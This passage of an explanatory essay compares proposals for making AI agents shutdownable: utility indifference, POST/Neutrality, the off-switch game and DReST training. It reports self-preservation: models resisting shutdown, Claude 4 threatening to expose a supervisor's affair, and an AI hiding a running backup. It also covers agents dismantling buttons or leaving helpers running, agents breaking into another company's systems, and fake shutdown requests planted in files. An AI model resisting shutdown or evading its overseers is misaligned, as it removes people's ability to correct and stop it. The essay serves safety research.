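The agent may even take its shutdown button apart. In Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the naively indifferent agent tolerates the button only while avoiding it has some downside for the agent. Carey considers it just as realistic that the agent could gain slightly from getting rid of the button, by finding another use for its materials or computing power.

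Soares and colleagues think this problem is harder to fix than managing the news, because the refund is central to how utility indifference works. They wanted an agent that would preserve its shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursue its normal goal. An agent that acts exactly as if nobody will press the button can't do both. They also note that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

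Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to make the repair, because the pressed case has its own term, which no compensation offsets. Repairing scores 9.9 and neglecting the fault scores 10 − 5 = 5. But the agent maintains only the equipment downstream of the intervention. If the designers intervene on the button, the agent maintains the wire that runs from it but not the button itself, because it evaluates that case as if the button were already pressed. Carey and Everitt intervene on the human's request, so their agent has a reason to maintain everything between the request and shutdown, but no reason to make sure the human knows when to request it.

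Thornley claims that POST-agents do better here than Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, but Neutrality makes this claim hard to accept in full. If the fault stops the shutdown signal from reaching the agent, repairing it makes early shutdown more likely and reduces the agent's utility by 0.1 whether shutdown comes early or late. Neutrality forbids giving up utility to shift probability between lengths of life, so it stops the agent from repairing the fault as well as from cutting the wire.

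The claim holds for equipment that the agent uses after it receives the signal. Thornley counts receiving the signal as shutdown, so a fault in the routine that halts the agent's machinery doesn't affect the length of its life. If designers have trained the agent to care about stopping cleanly, the fault makes a short life go worse, and the agent would repair it. An agent that cared only about paperclips would not, so the advantage comes from the preferences that designers add to POST.

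An off-switch agent values the switch for the information it provides. If the agent is 50% sure that its task is worth +10 rather than −10 to the human, the fault reduces the value of deferring by 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.25. This is more than the agent loses by repairing the switch, so it makes the repair. If it is 90% sure, the fault reduces the value of deferring by only 0.05, and the agent does not repair the switch.

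| Agent | Repair | Neglect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-indifferent | 9.9 | 10 | Neglect |
| Causally indifferent, fault after the point of intervention | 9.9 | 5 | Repair |
| Neutral, fault before the signal arrives | 9.8 | 10 | Neglect |
| Neutral and trained to stop cleanly, fault after the signal arrives | 9.8 | 5 | Repair |
| Off-switch, 50% sure of its task | 4.9 | 4.75 | Repair |
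| Off-switch, 90% sure of its task | 8.9 | 8.95 | Neglect |

In this table, each neutral agent gives early and late shutdown equal weight, and the repair reduces its utility in both. A confident off-switch agent that neglects its switch is doing what it thinks is best for the human, whose utility the repair would reduce. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether its confidence is justified. Safe interruptibility doesn't address upkeep, since, according to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong's theorems concern agents that can't modify themselves. A shutdown-seeking agent has a strong reason to keep its button working.

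### Subagents that keep running

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It could program the machines to stop safely when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, but this takes time and computing power. A utility-indifferent agent won't use either on this, for the same reason that it won't repair its switch.

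A causally indifferent agent will make the machines stop as long as the expected penalty for leaving them running is larger than the utility it loses by stopping them. Designers therefore have to decide how large the penalty should be. Soares and colleagues warn against telling an agent to pass on shutdown behaviour no matter what it has to give up, since it might then spend resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The larger the penalty, the more the agent will spend on such checks. With a penalty of a million units of utility, it would give up as much as one unit to remove a one-in-a-million chance that a machine fails to stop.

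If an off-switch agent expects to learn from people's decisions to stop the machines it builds, it builds machines that they can stop. Like the incentive to maintain the switch, this incentive disappears as the agent becomes more confident. An agent with the wrong goal can't be relied on at all. Carey describes one that is hard-wired to obey shutdown instructions but has a sign error in its reward function. It takes a route on which nobody can give it the instruction, and Carey counts this as a failure to ensure that subagents obey shutdown commands.

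Thornley answers that a POST-agent that wants help will usually copy itself, because copying a list of parameters is easy. The copies will also be neutral, so they won't resist shutdown either. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change those parameters without damaging the helper's abilities. That would probably require a training process, and the agent would then have to solve its own version of the alignment problem. Thornley thinks people could watch for and train against attempts to make such helpers more easily than they could watch for and train against every possible way of resisting shutdown.

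This is a good answer for subagents as capable as the agent, but many useful ones are much simpler. The software that runs a crane doesn't need to be a copy of the agent, and a program that ignores the shutdown signal is no harder to write than one that obeys it. An agent could also enlist another developer's model without training anything, and that model might not be neutral. In Thornley's own coin example, a neutral agent builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf.

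Copies raise another problem because Neutrality only concerns the length of an agent's own life. Suppose that a copy wants paperclips and that the original agent will make three more if it keeps running. For any given length of its own life, the copy gets more paperclips if the original survives. If it can raise the original's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9 by giving up one paperclip, it expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 paperclips. It would therefore guard the original's button while leaving its own alone, and the original would have the same reason to guard the copy's. Designers could remove this motive by using a single shutdown signal for the original and all its copies, and training each to measure the length of its life by that signal.

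## What happens when each proposal's assumptions are false

People need a shutdown button most when they have made a mistake in building the agent. Every proposal requires some part of the agent to work correctly, but some require far more than others. The off-switch game requires the most, because the agent's reason to defer comes from its beliefs about what people want.

### A sign error in the off-switch game

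In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey gives a robot a choice between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which value is correct, and the human tells the robot what to do. But in one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot scores the risky action at 2 or 54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of all cases the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with perfect orders, the human can't average better than about −1.05.

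An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutdown is worth 0, and the robot thinks that continuing is worth either 2 or 54. An order to shut down might change its mind about which, but neither answer favours stopping. Carey compares this with several other designs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
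| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 on average |
| Hard-coded to obey, but can avoid the button | Takes a route with no button | No |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the working robot | No, the average is 0 |
| Compensation, and avoiding the button loses a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Compensation, and avoiding the button gains a little | Takes a route with no button | No |

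The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A working robot earns 1, and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0. In the third design, the robot knows that people sometimes give the wrong order, so it can be sure of continuing only if it stays away from the button.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about deferring to a rational human doesn't cover this robot, because the theorem assumes the robot has the right beliefs about the reward. Carey points out that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same problem. To rule out all such errors, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, but no computer could reason over every possible world and set of values.

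### Wrong models of people

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and learns from these orders what the human values. They prove that the best such robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational, and otherwise does better by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

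Disobedience is harmless if the robot's model of people is correct. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included things the human didn't care about obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the model too complex rather than too simple.

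They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. Almost any single order makes sense for some set of preferences, so a robot that picks the preferences that best explain an order should nearly always agree with the first one it receives. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can make sense of each order considered separately. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. This improved results when the model was missing something and didn't worsen them otherwise.

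But the check relies on other parts of the robot. Carey imagines a bug that makes a robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action and always perform the bad one. The robot still predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down.

A wrong model can also make manipulation much more harmful. In Carey and Everitt's three-option example, an agent that manipulates people and decodes their answers scores 4/3 on average, compared with 2/3 for an agent that leaves them alone and obeys. But if the manipulating agent has the wrong model of how manipulation distorts the answers, its average score falls to −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. This agent would shut down only when somebody asked for option 1.

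By these figures, manipulation is worth the risk to any agent more than two-thirds sure of its model. An agent that leaves people alone and obeys achieves 2/3 whichever model is right.

### An agent that expects to learn more

Even an agent with no bugs may stop deferring once it has learned all it can from people. The essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and argues that an agent that expects to reach this point has a reason to resist shutdown before then.

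Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, but when its programmer rushes to the off-switch, it concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. If it bets on one of the other two theories, or makes half of each product, it expects half of the best possible result. If it accepts shutdown, people will pursue what they really want, so shutdown is the better choice if they would achieve more than half of the best possible result. With 100 equally likely theories left instead of two, they would only have to achieve more than 1%. This is why wide uncertainty seems to make an agent defer.

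But the AI can also prevent the shutdown, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If learning is easy, the AI expects nearly the best possible result however many theories it started with. Wide uncertainty makes guessing less attractive, but it doesn't make shutdown better than learning first. In the example, the AI finds out that people's favourite colour is red and fills the universe with red paperclips, even though nobody wanted them.

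Giving the agent uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't solve the problem. According to *updated deference*, the agent would eventually decide that it had learned everything it could, average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average like any fixed goal. It would also resist changes to its learning rule, for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

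Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. An AI with a wide prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If observing might itself do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the AI would have the usual reason to let people veto the observation. Russell added that an AI could still do well if its prior left out the exact truth. If the prior contained a goal that was only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

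Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

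Wide uncertainty does help, since the simulated robots with broader models obeyed more. But Carey's faulty robot was uncertain too, and both possibilities it considered favoured carrying on. The agent has to take seriously the possibility that it should be off, and in particular that its way of learning about people is wrong. Otherwise, it can only interpret an order to shut down as a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its estimate of the human's preferences never follows an order unless at least one of the preferences it considers could justify it. Designers who have left out a possibility usually don't know which one, so they can't count on wide uncertainty to protect them from their mistakes.

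Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that people can check thoroughly. The module would override the rest of the system, and the agent would have no reason to damage it and a slight reason to keep it, even if the agent's reward and prior were wrong.

### Indifference with the wrong goal

Utility indifference doesn't depend on the agent having a correct goal. Carey's faulty robot values the risky action at 54 when it is really worth −50. If the robot receives the same 54 for shutting down, the error gives it no reason to resist. Designers can therefore be completely wrong about the task and still be able to switch the agent off, which is the main strength of indifference compared with the off-switch game.

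The last two rows of the table, which use Carey's naive form of compensation, show that the designers can't safely overlook a small side benefit. If they instead give the robot the utility it would expect from avoiding shutdown altogether, shutting down is worth exactly as much as the best alternative, so the robot could choose either.

If the designers let the human break ties, the human would have to make every decision in which the robot could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown, because shutting down would tie with the best alternative each time. Carey thinks this would defeat the purpose of an autonomous robot and leaves the problem unsolved.

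The objection is weaker against the version by Soares and colleagues. In that version, the agent's first action fixes the compensation, so after a press the agent strictly prefers to shut down. Its indifference affects only what it does beforehand to make a press more or less likely. A fixed bonus fails whenever the value of the task changes too much, whereas exact compensation fails only if interfering with the button happens to benefit the agent. Holtman's remedy makes interference reduce the agent's output, but a side benefit the designers missed could outweigh that loss.

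Safe interruptibility also works when the agent has the wrong goal, because the override stops the agent, as it does for Carey's hard-coded robot. Its most important assumption is that the agent ignores the override when planning. Carey's robot knew it was hard-coded to obey, so it took the route with no button, which it could do without breaking anything. An agent that planned as though nobody would interrupt it wouldn't choose that route to escape interruption, but it would still take it if the route were slightly more rewarding.

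### When resisting shutdown costs nothing

The incomplete-preferences proposal also tolerates a wrong goal, but it depends on the assumption that resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off than it could have been in a life of the same length. Thornley calls this assumption "Resisting Shutdown is Costly" and discusses two situations in which it fails.

In the first case, the agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so people can no longer switch the agent off. It has put all its resources into making paperclips, so it has no better alternative. Thornley proposes adding spare shutdown mechanisms, since the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else.

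This works for coincidences but not for Carey's side benefits. If the agent can use the parts or computing power of its shutdown equipment to make paperclips, dismantling the equipment gives it more paperclips whether its life is short or long. The same is true of every spare mechanism. Designers would have to ensure that the equipment was worth nothing to the agent, or that taking it apart would leave the agent with fewer paperclips overall.

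The second is the agent that takes surviving after it has resisted as evidence of its own power. Thornley's full set of options shows why he expects it to make only a token effort:

| Option | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Resist with many resources | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 0.1001 | 0 | 11 |

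Neutrality rules out a serious attempt to resist shutdown, because a feeble attempt leaves the agent better off if it runs for a long time and no worse off if it runs for a short time. People can then still switch the agent off almost as easily as if it hadn't resisted. Thornley says people could also give agents more to lose by resisting, for instance by pledging not to trade with any agent they catch doing so.

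The argument about feeble attempts depends on the claim that resistance using few resources rarely works, which may not be true of software. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it has administrator rights. With them, it could cancel a shutdown with one command and make 10 paperclips in a long life instead of 3. If it allows shutdown, it has a 10% chance of a long life, in which it would make an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 paperclips. If it tries the command and has a long life, it almost certainly has the rights, so the average rises to about 9.6. Its average in a short life is the same either way, apart from any paperclips lost by trying the command. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and weights both lengths equally would therefore try the command, raising its chance of a long life from 10% to 64%, unless trying it lost more than about 1.2 paperclips.

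Thornley's proposal also fails if the agent assigns zero probability to some length of life. An agent certain that its resistance would succeed would have no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, so it would choose at random and sometimes resist.

### When "shutdown" is badly defined

Shutdown-seeking agents depend on their barrier and on the definition of shutdown. If the barrier is missing, the agent may switch itself off and do no work, like the robot with a large shutdown reward in Carey's table. A bad definition is more dangerous and affects all the proposals.

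Carey and Everitt note that unplugging a simple system is enough, but unplugging a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. They write that an agent that shuts down would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user. Thorstad likewise allows the right response to a shutdown request to vary with the circumstances.

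The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* finds that the Act doesn't define a safe state. Of the forty laws and other governance instruments the study surveys, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again.

Suppose the designers define shutdown as the end of the agent's own process, and the agent has delegated its work to helpers. A utility-indifferent agent ends its process when the shutdown button is pressed but leaves its helpers running. A causally indifferent agent makes sure in advance that its process can stop, but the penalty for disobedience doesn't apply to the helpers. An override designed for safe interruptibility replaces only one agent's actions. A shutdown-seeking agent achieves its goal as soon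 as its own process ends.

A neutral agent may have a reason to leave something running after it shuts down. Suppose it makes one paperclip if it is shut down early and three if it is shut down late, and it can give up one paperclip to build a machine that will make five more after the shutdown. If the agent's goal counts those five, building the machine raises the total from one to five for an early shutdown and from three to seven for a late one. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the machine, even though the machine does not delay the agent's shutdown. Designers could prevent this by counting only what the agent makes before shutdown, or by defining shutdown to include stopping everything the agent has set in motion.

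An off-switch agent with a wrong prior might hide its helpers from people, even though one with sound beliefs would reveal them if people needed to know. *Updated deference* describes an AI that lets people switch off its original hardware while a secret backup keeps running, so that they think they have succeeded and stop trying. Even when an AI has no such plan, people may not know what to switch off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

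The proposals differ more when stopping is dangerous. Suppose a robot runs an electricity network, and switching the robot off abruptly would cause a blackout worth −20 to the human. The robot's current plan is worth either +10 or −10. In the off-switch game, a rational human who knew this would never use the switch, because even the bad plan is better than a blackout. The robot would then learn nothing by deferring and would have no reason to keep the switch. If the human didn't know about the blackout, the robot would have a reason to block the switch for the human's own good.

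A utility-indifferent agent with a crude definition of shutdown would obey and cause the blackout. So the indifferent agent does worse than the off-switch robot if the human is wrong about the danger, but better if the AI is wrong. With safe interruptibility, designers can write an interruption policy that hands the network over gradually, and they can build a similar routine into an indifferent agent's shutdown goal. But the agent or its override then keeps running the network after someone has asked it to stop, so people need another way to stop it if the handover goes wrong.

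## What training has achieved and what it costs in performance

Experiments with trained agents cover only some of the five proposals. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) names three approaches with experimental support: safe interruptibility, the incomplete-preferences proposal and Hudson's change to the agent's goal. Hudson's method closely resembles utility indifference, because the agent acts as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty but accepts the request when it comes. The paper names no trained agent that uses Armstrong's or Holtman's compensatory reward or that seeks shutdown. Cullen and colleagues consider many of the proposals hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents.

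Researchers have simulated some of the other proposals. Holtman's factory agent stopped lobbying once it had the right correction, and simulated robots in the off-switch game deferred when they were unsure. But the researchers wrote the objective or the deferral rule into these agents, so the simulations don't show that training could produce either.

The two proposals that researchers have trained most directly suit different learning algorithms. According to Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, safe interruptibility does not work with policy gradient methods, which developers use to train language-model agents. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that the agent never earns reward for avoiding shutdown, and the agent might still learn to avoid it by generalising wrongly. Their own method needs an algorithm that adjusts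 the policy directly, because standard versions of value-based methods such as Q-learning can't learn to choose at random.

### How DReST rewards random choice

An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths. Ordinary training works against this because the agent learns to always choose whichever length earns more reward. Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) is a reward function that makes random choice between lengths the best policy. The agent plays the same small world in a series of rounds, and the reward for a length shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices.

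In each round, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could collect in a round of the chosen length. The current round is number i, there are k available lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds in the series with the same length as this one. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is positive for lengths it has chosen more often than that and negative for lengths it has chosen less often. Since λ is between 0 and 1, a positive exponent reduces the reward and a negative one increases it.

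Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can, so that c/m is 1. The reward in the first round is 1 whichever length the agent chooses. If it chooses the longer length, the reward in the second round is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for choosing the longer length again, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, for choosing the shorter one. If it chose the longer length every time, its reward in the 64th round would be less than 0.04.

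An agent with a memory would alternate between lengths, but one without a memory has to use the same probabilities in every round. Over two rounds, an agent that always chooses a long life earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, while one that chooses each length half the time earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 2 on average. Any bias towards one length makes repetition more likely and lowers the expected total. Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring a length for offering more coins. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one round, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible whichever length it chooses.

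### The Usefulness and Neutrality scores

Two scores measure how close an agent comes to this ideal. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of life it has chosen:

Usefulness = sum over lengths of P(length) × (expected coins at that length) / (most coins possible at that length).

The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness:

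Neutrality score = −sum over lengths of P(length) × log₂ P(length).

With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short life or one worth 3 in a long life. If it always lives long and takes the 3, it scores 1 on Usefulness and 0 on Neutrality. If it chooses each length half the time and takes the best coin available, it scores 1 on both. If it always lives long but takes the 2, it scores 2/3 on Usefulness.

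The Neutrality score measures how randomly an agent chooses between earlier and later shutdown. It differs from the condition called Neutrality, which forbids the agent to give up anything to change the probability of shutdown. Under Thornley's theory, an agent with a high score should also meet the condition, but this needs a separate test.

### Agents in small grids

Thornley and colleagues began with agents that stored their policies in a table instead of a neural network. In the main experiment, each agent had four steps to move around a grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and could press a button to get four more. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, each for 131,072 rounds. The DReST agents averaged 0.90 on Usefulness and 0.99 on Neutrality, compared with 0.94 and 0.20 for the ordinary agents. They also learned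 to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each round trains both Usefulness and Neutrality.

Developers of a more capable agent may not know the most it could achieve in a life of each length, so they couldn't calculate m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the division by m. One coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.01 to 100. With λ at 0.9, the Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This is a loose standard, since an agent reaches 0.5 by choosing its less favoured length only 11% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that it is enough, because someone who could pick an option directly but tosses a biased coin instead has no good reason to give anything up to bias the coin further. Designers can also reduce λ, which makes the agent choose more evenly between lengths.

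Cullen and colleagues tested whether these habits carry over to worlds the agent has never seen. They used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of grids with two coins and a button that gave it more time. The model had five options, such as pressing the button and taking the larger coin. They tested it on 1,000 descriptions with higher coin values.

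| Agent | Reward | Usefulness on new tasks | Neutrality score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The ordinary agents had higher Usefulness on the training grids, but the DReST agents did better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. The DReST agents' choices of length were still fairly uneven. An agent that scored 0.75 in every grid would choose its less favoured length about 21% of the time. The language model came closer to an even split, with 436 long lives and 564 short ones.

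Results on training time were mixed. The DReST agents overtook the ordinary ones on new grids within the first 10 million of their 100 million training steps, but the language model took much longer to reach maximum Usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

### From random choice to accepting shutdown

In an early test of whether this training makes a model accept shutdown, Cullen and colleagues gave versions of Llama-3.2-3B a set of 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer reduced oversight and raised the model's expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone earned more reward for any given length of time before shutdown. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model trained with DReST. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that had only learned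 to choose randomly between two options would influence the overseer about 50% of the time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before DReST training, Qwen gave long lives a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. Training on 2,048 prompts brought both close to 0.5 on kinds of task they had not been trained on. The researchers also gave the models 500 choices with the same structure as Thornley's paperclip example. In each, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible length of life. None of the training prompts involved uncertain outcomes like these.

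| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before and after | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, since it would have moved Llama's result up towards 0.5, not down. But Neutrality requires that the agent *never* pay. These models almost never pay when they always take the most likely option. When they choose options in proportion to their probabilities, Qwen still pays in about three cases out of ten.

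Further tests suggest that the two models learned different behaviours. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for every length of life, was close to indifferent when it did not affect those scores, and tended to avoid it when it lowered them. This is roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama still tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, which looks more like a general aversion. Such an aversion is safe in these tests, but Thornley designed POST for cases in which training fails to make an aversion reliable.

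The researchers compared the two larger models with their original versions, not with versions trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so some of the change may come from training on this kind of question. All the language-model tests were multiple choice. Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents that use computers and to check whether POST carries over to new situations more reliably than other conditions do.

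### How current language models respond to shutdown

Developers did not use any of the five proposals to build today's leading language models, so tests of these models mainly show where a developer applying one would start.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

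Instructing the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if shutdown interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. This rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

At Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad reports that it was enough to explain that the way to shut down was to keep fetching problems. Telling the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them also worked, though a survival drive should have produced the most resistance in that case. The results are consistent with models trying to finish a task when the instructions left unclear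 whether the shutdown was meant to override it.

But a clear instruction only helps if the agent is disposed to follow it. Thorstad also mentions an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this is poor evidence about what they would do if their actions were leading to catastrophe.

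Biyani and colleagues dealt with one source of confusion by letting models check a signature on each shutdown request. With this check, refusals were rare. Before adding it, they had run the same requests as plain text on two of their benchmarks. They had also hidden fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The results on command-line tasks were:

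| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

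Without a signature check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the fakes when it had no check. With the check available, it obeyed every genuine request. Across both benchmarks, in 77% of the failures without a check, the model kept working and did not say that it was refusing.

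In the recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and confirmed that it was genuine. Some models treated the request as a reason to hurry. After receiving a message that most of the budget was gone and that it should stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". DeepSeek's failure rate on one coding benchmark rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end, and claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common late in the task.

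### What these tests say about the five proposals

In the formal models, the agent can always tell when the button has been pressed. A language model has to decide whether a message really comes from its operator, and none of the five proposals helps with this. If an indifferent or neutral agent mistook a genuine request for a fake, it would carry on as if nobody had pressed the button. Developers therefore need something like a signature check whichever proposal they choose.

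The failures after a confirmed signature are closer to the problem the proposals address. In Soares and colleagues' version of utility indifference, an agent that sees the button pressed gains nothing by finishing its task, because the compensation is already fixed. A POST-agent could treat receiving the shutdown signal as the end of its life, and its designers would have to train it to care about stopping cleanly.

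The proposals differ mostly in what an agent does before anyone asks it to stop, and the signature experiments don't test that. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. Their models also worked towards goals given to them in a prompt. An agent that had learned a bad goal in training might resist shutdown more, and utility indifference and POST are largely meant for such agents.

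Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Biyani and colleagues used other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the sessions with real developers, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use.

### What each proposal gives up

Utility indifference makes an agent plan as if nobody will stop it. In Thornley's choice between $1 now and $3 later, it always waits for the $3, which is better for its user only if the chance of an early shutdown is below two-thirds. A safely interruptible learner has a similar weakness, which is why the Q-learning robot kept going outside when it would have received more reward indoors.

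A shutdown-seeking agent works only while a barrier keeps it from shutting itself down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that Martin and colleagues' agent shuts itself down immediately if it can. An agent with a 1% chance each day of getting past its barrier would work for about 100 days on average, and a more capable agent with a 10% chance would work for about ten. Unless designers keep strengthening the barrier, they get less work from the agent as it becomes more capable.

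Off-switch agents need people to spend time reviewing their tasks. If a robot is 90% sure of each task, its human has to review ten tasks for every bad one they catch, and at 99% they have to review a hundred. Someone who approves almost everything may stop reading carefully, and the more confident robot should stop asking once that person makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. Reviews therefore catch the fewest bad tasks when the robot is most competent, which is also when people would most like to leave it unsupervised.

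Neutral agents are reckless with their own futures. Thornley's example of the agent that steals for an extra dollar shows how much this can cost:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Value if shutdown is early | Value if shutdown is late | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| Steal | 99% | 2 | 102 | 3 |
| Steal, after retraining | 99% | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The agent gives up 97 on average to gain that dollar, and it would do the same to gain a cent.

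Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets people shut it down. Once they retrain it to count theft as a loss, as in the last row, it prefers to work. Some researchers worry that people will get only one chance to build a powerful agent correctly, because a badly built one won't let them try again. On Thornley's plan, people would only have to get POST right the first time and could correct everything else later.

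Retraining changes the agent's preferences about theft, but the agent remains indifferent to whether its conduct gets it shut down. It would still pester its user's customers to earn an extra dollar, even if the user was certain to switch it off in response. People would have to find and correct each such habit separately, and they would lose the agent's future work each time. Thornley agrees that neutral agents will remain reckless in this sense, but expects repeated retraining to remove the bad effects.

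### Thorstad's safety tax

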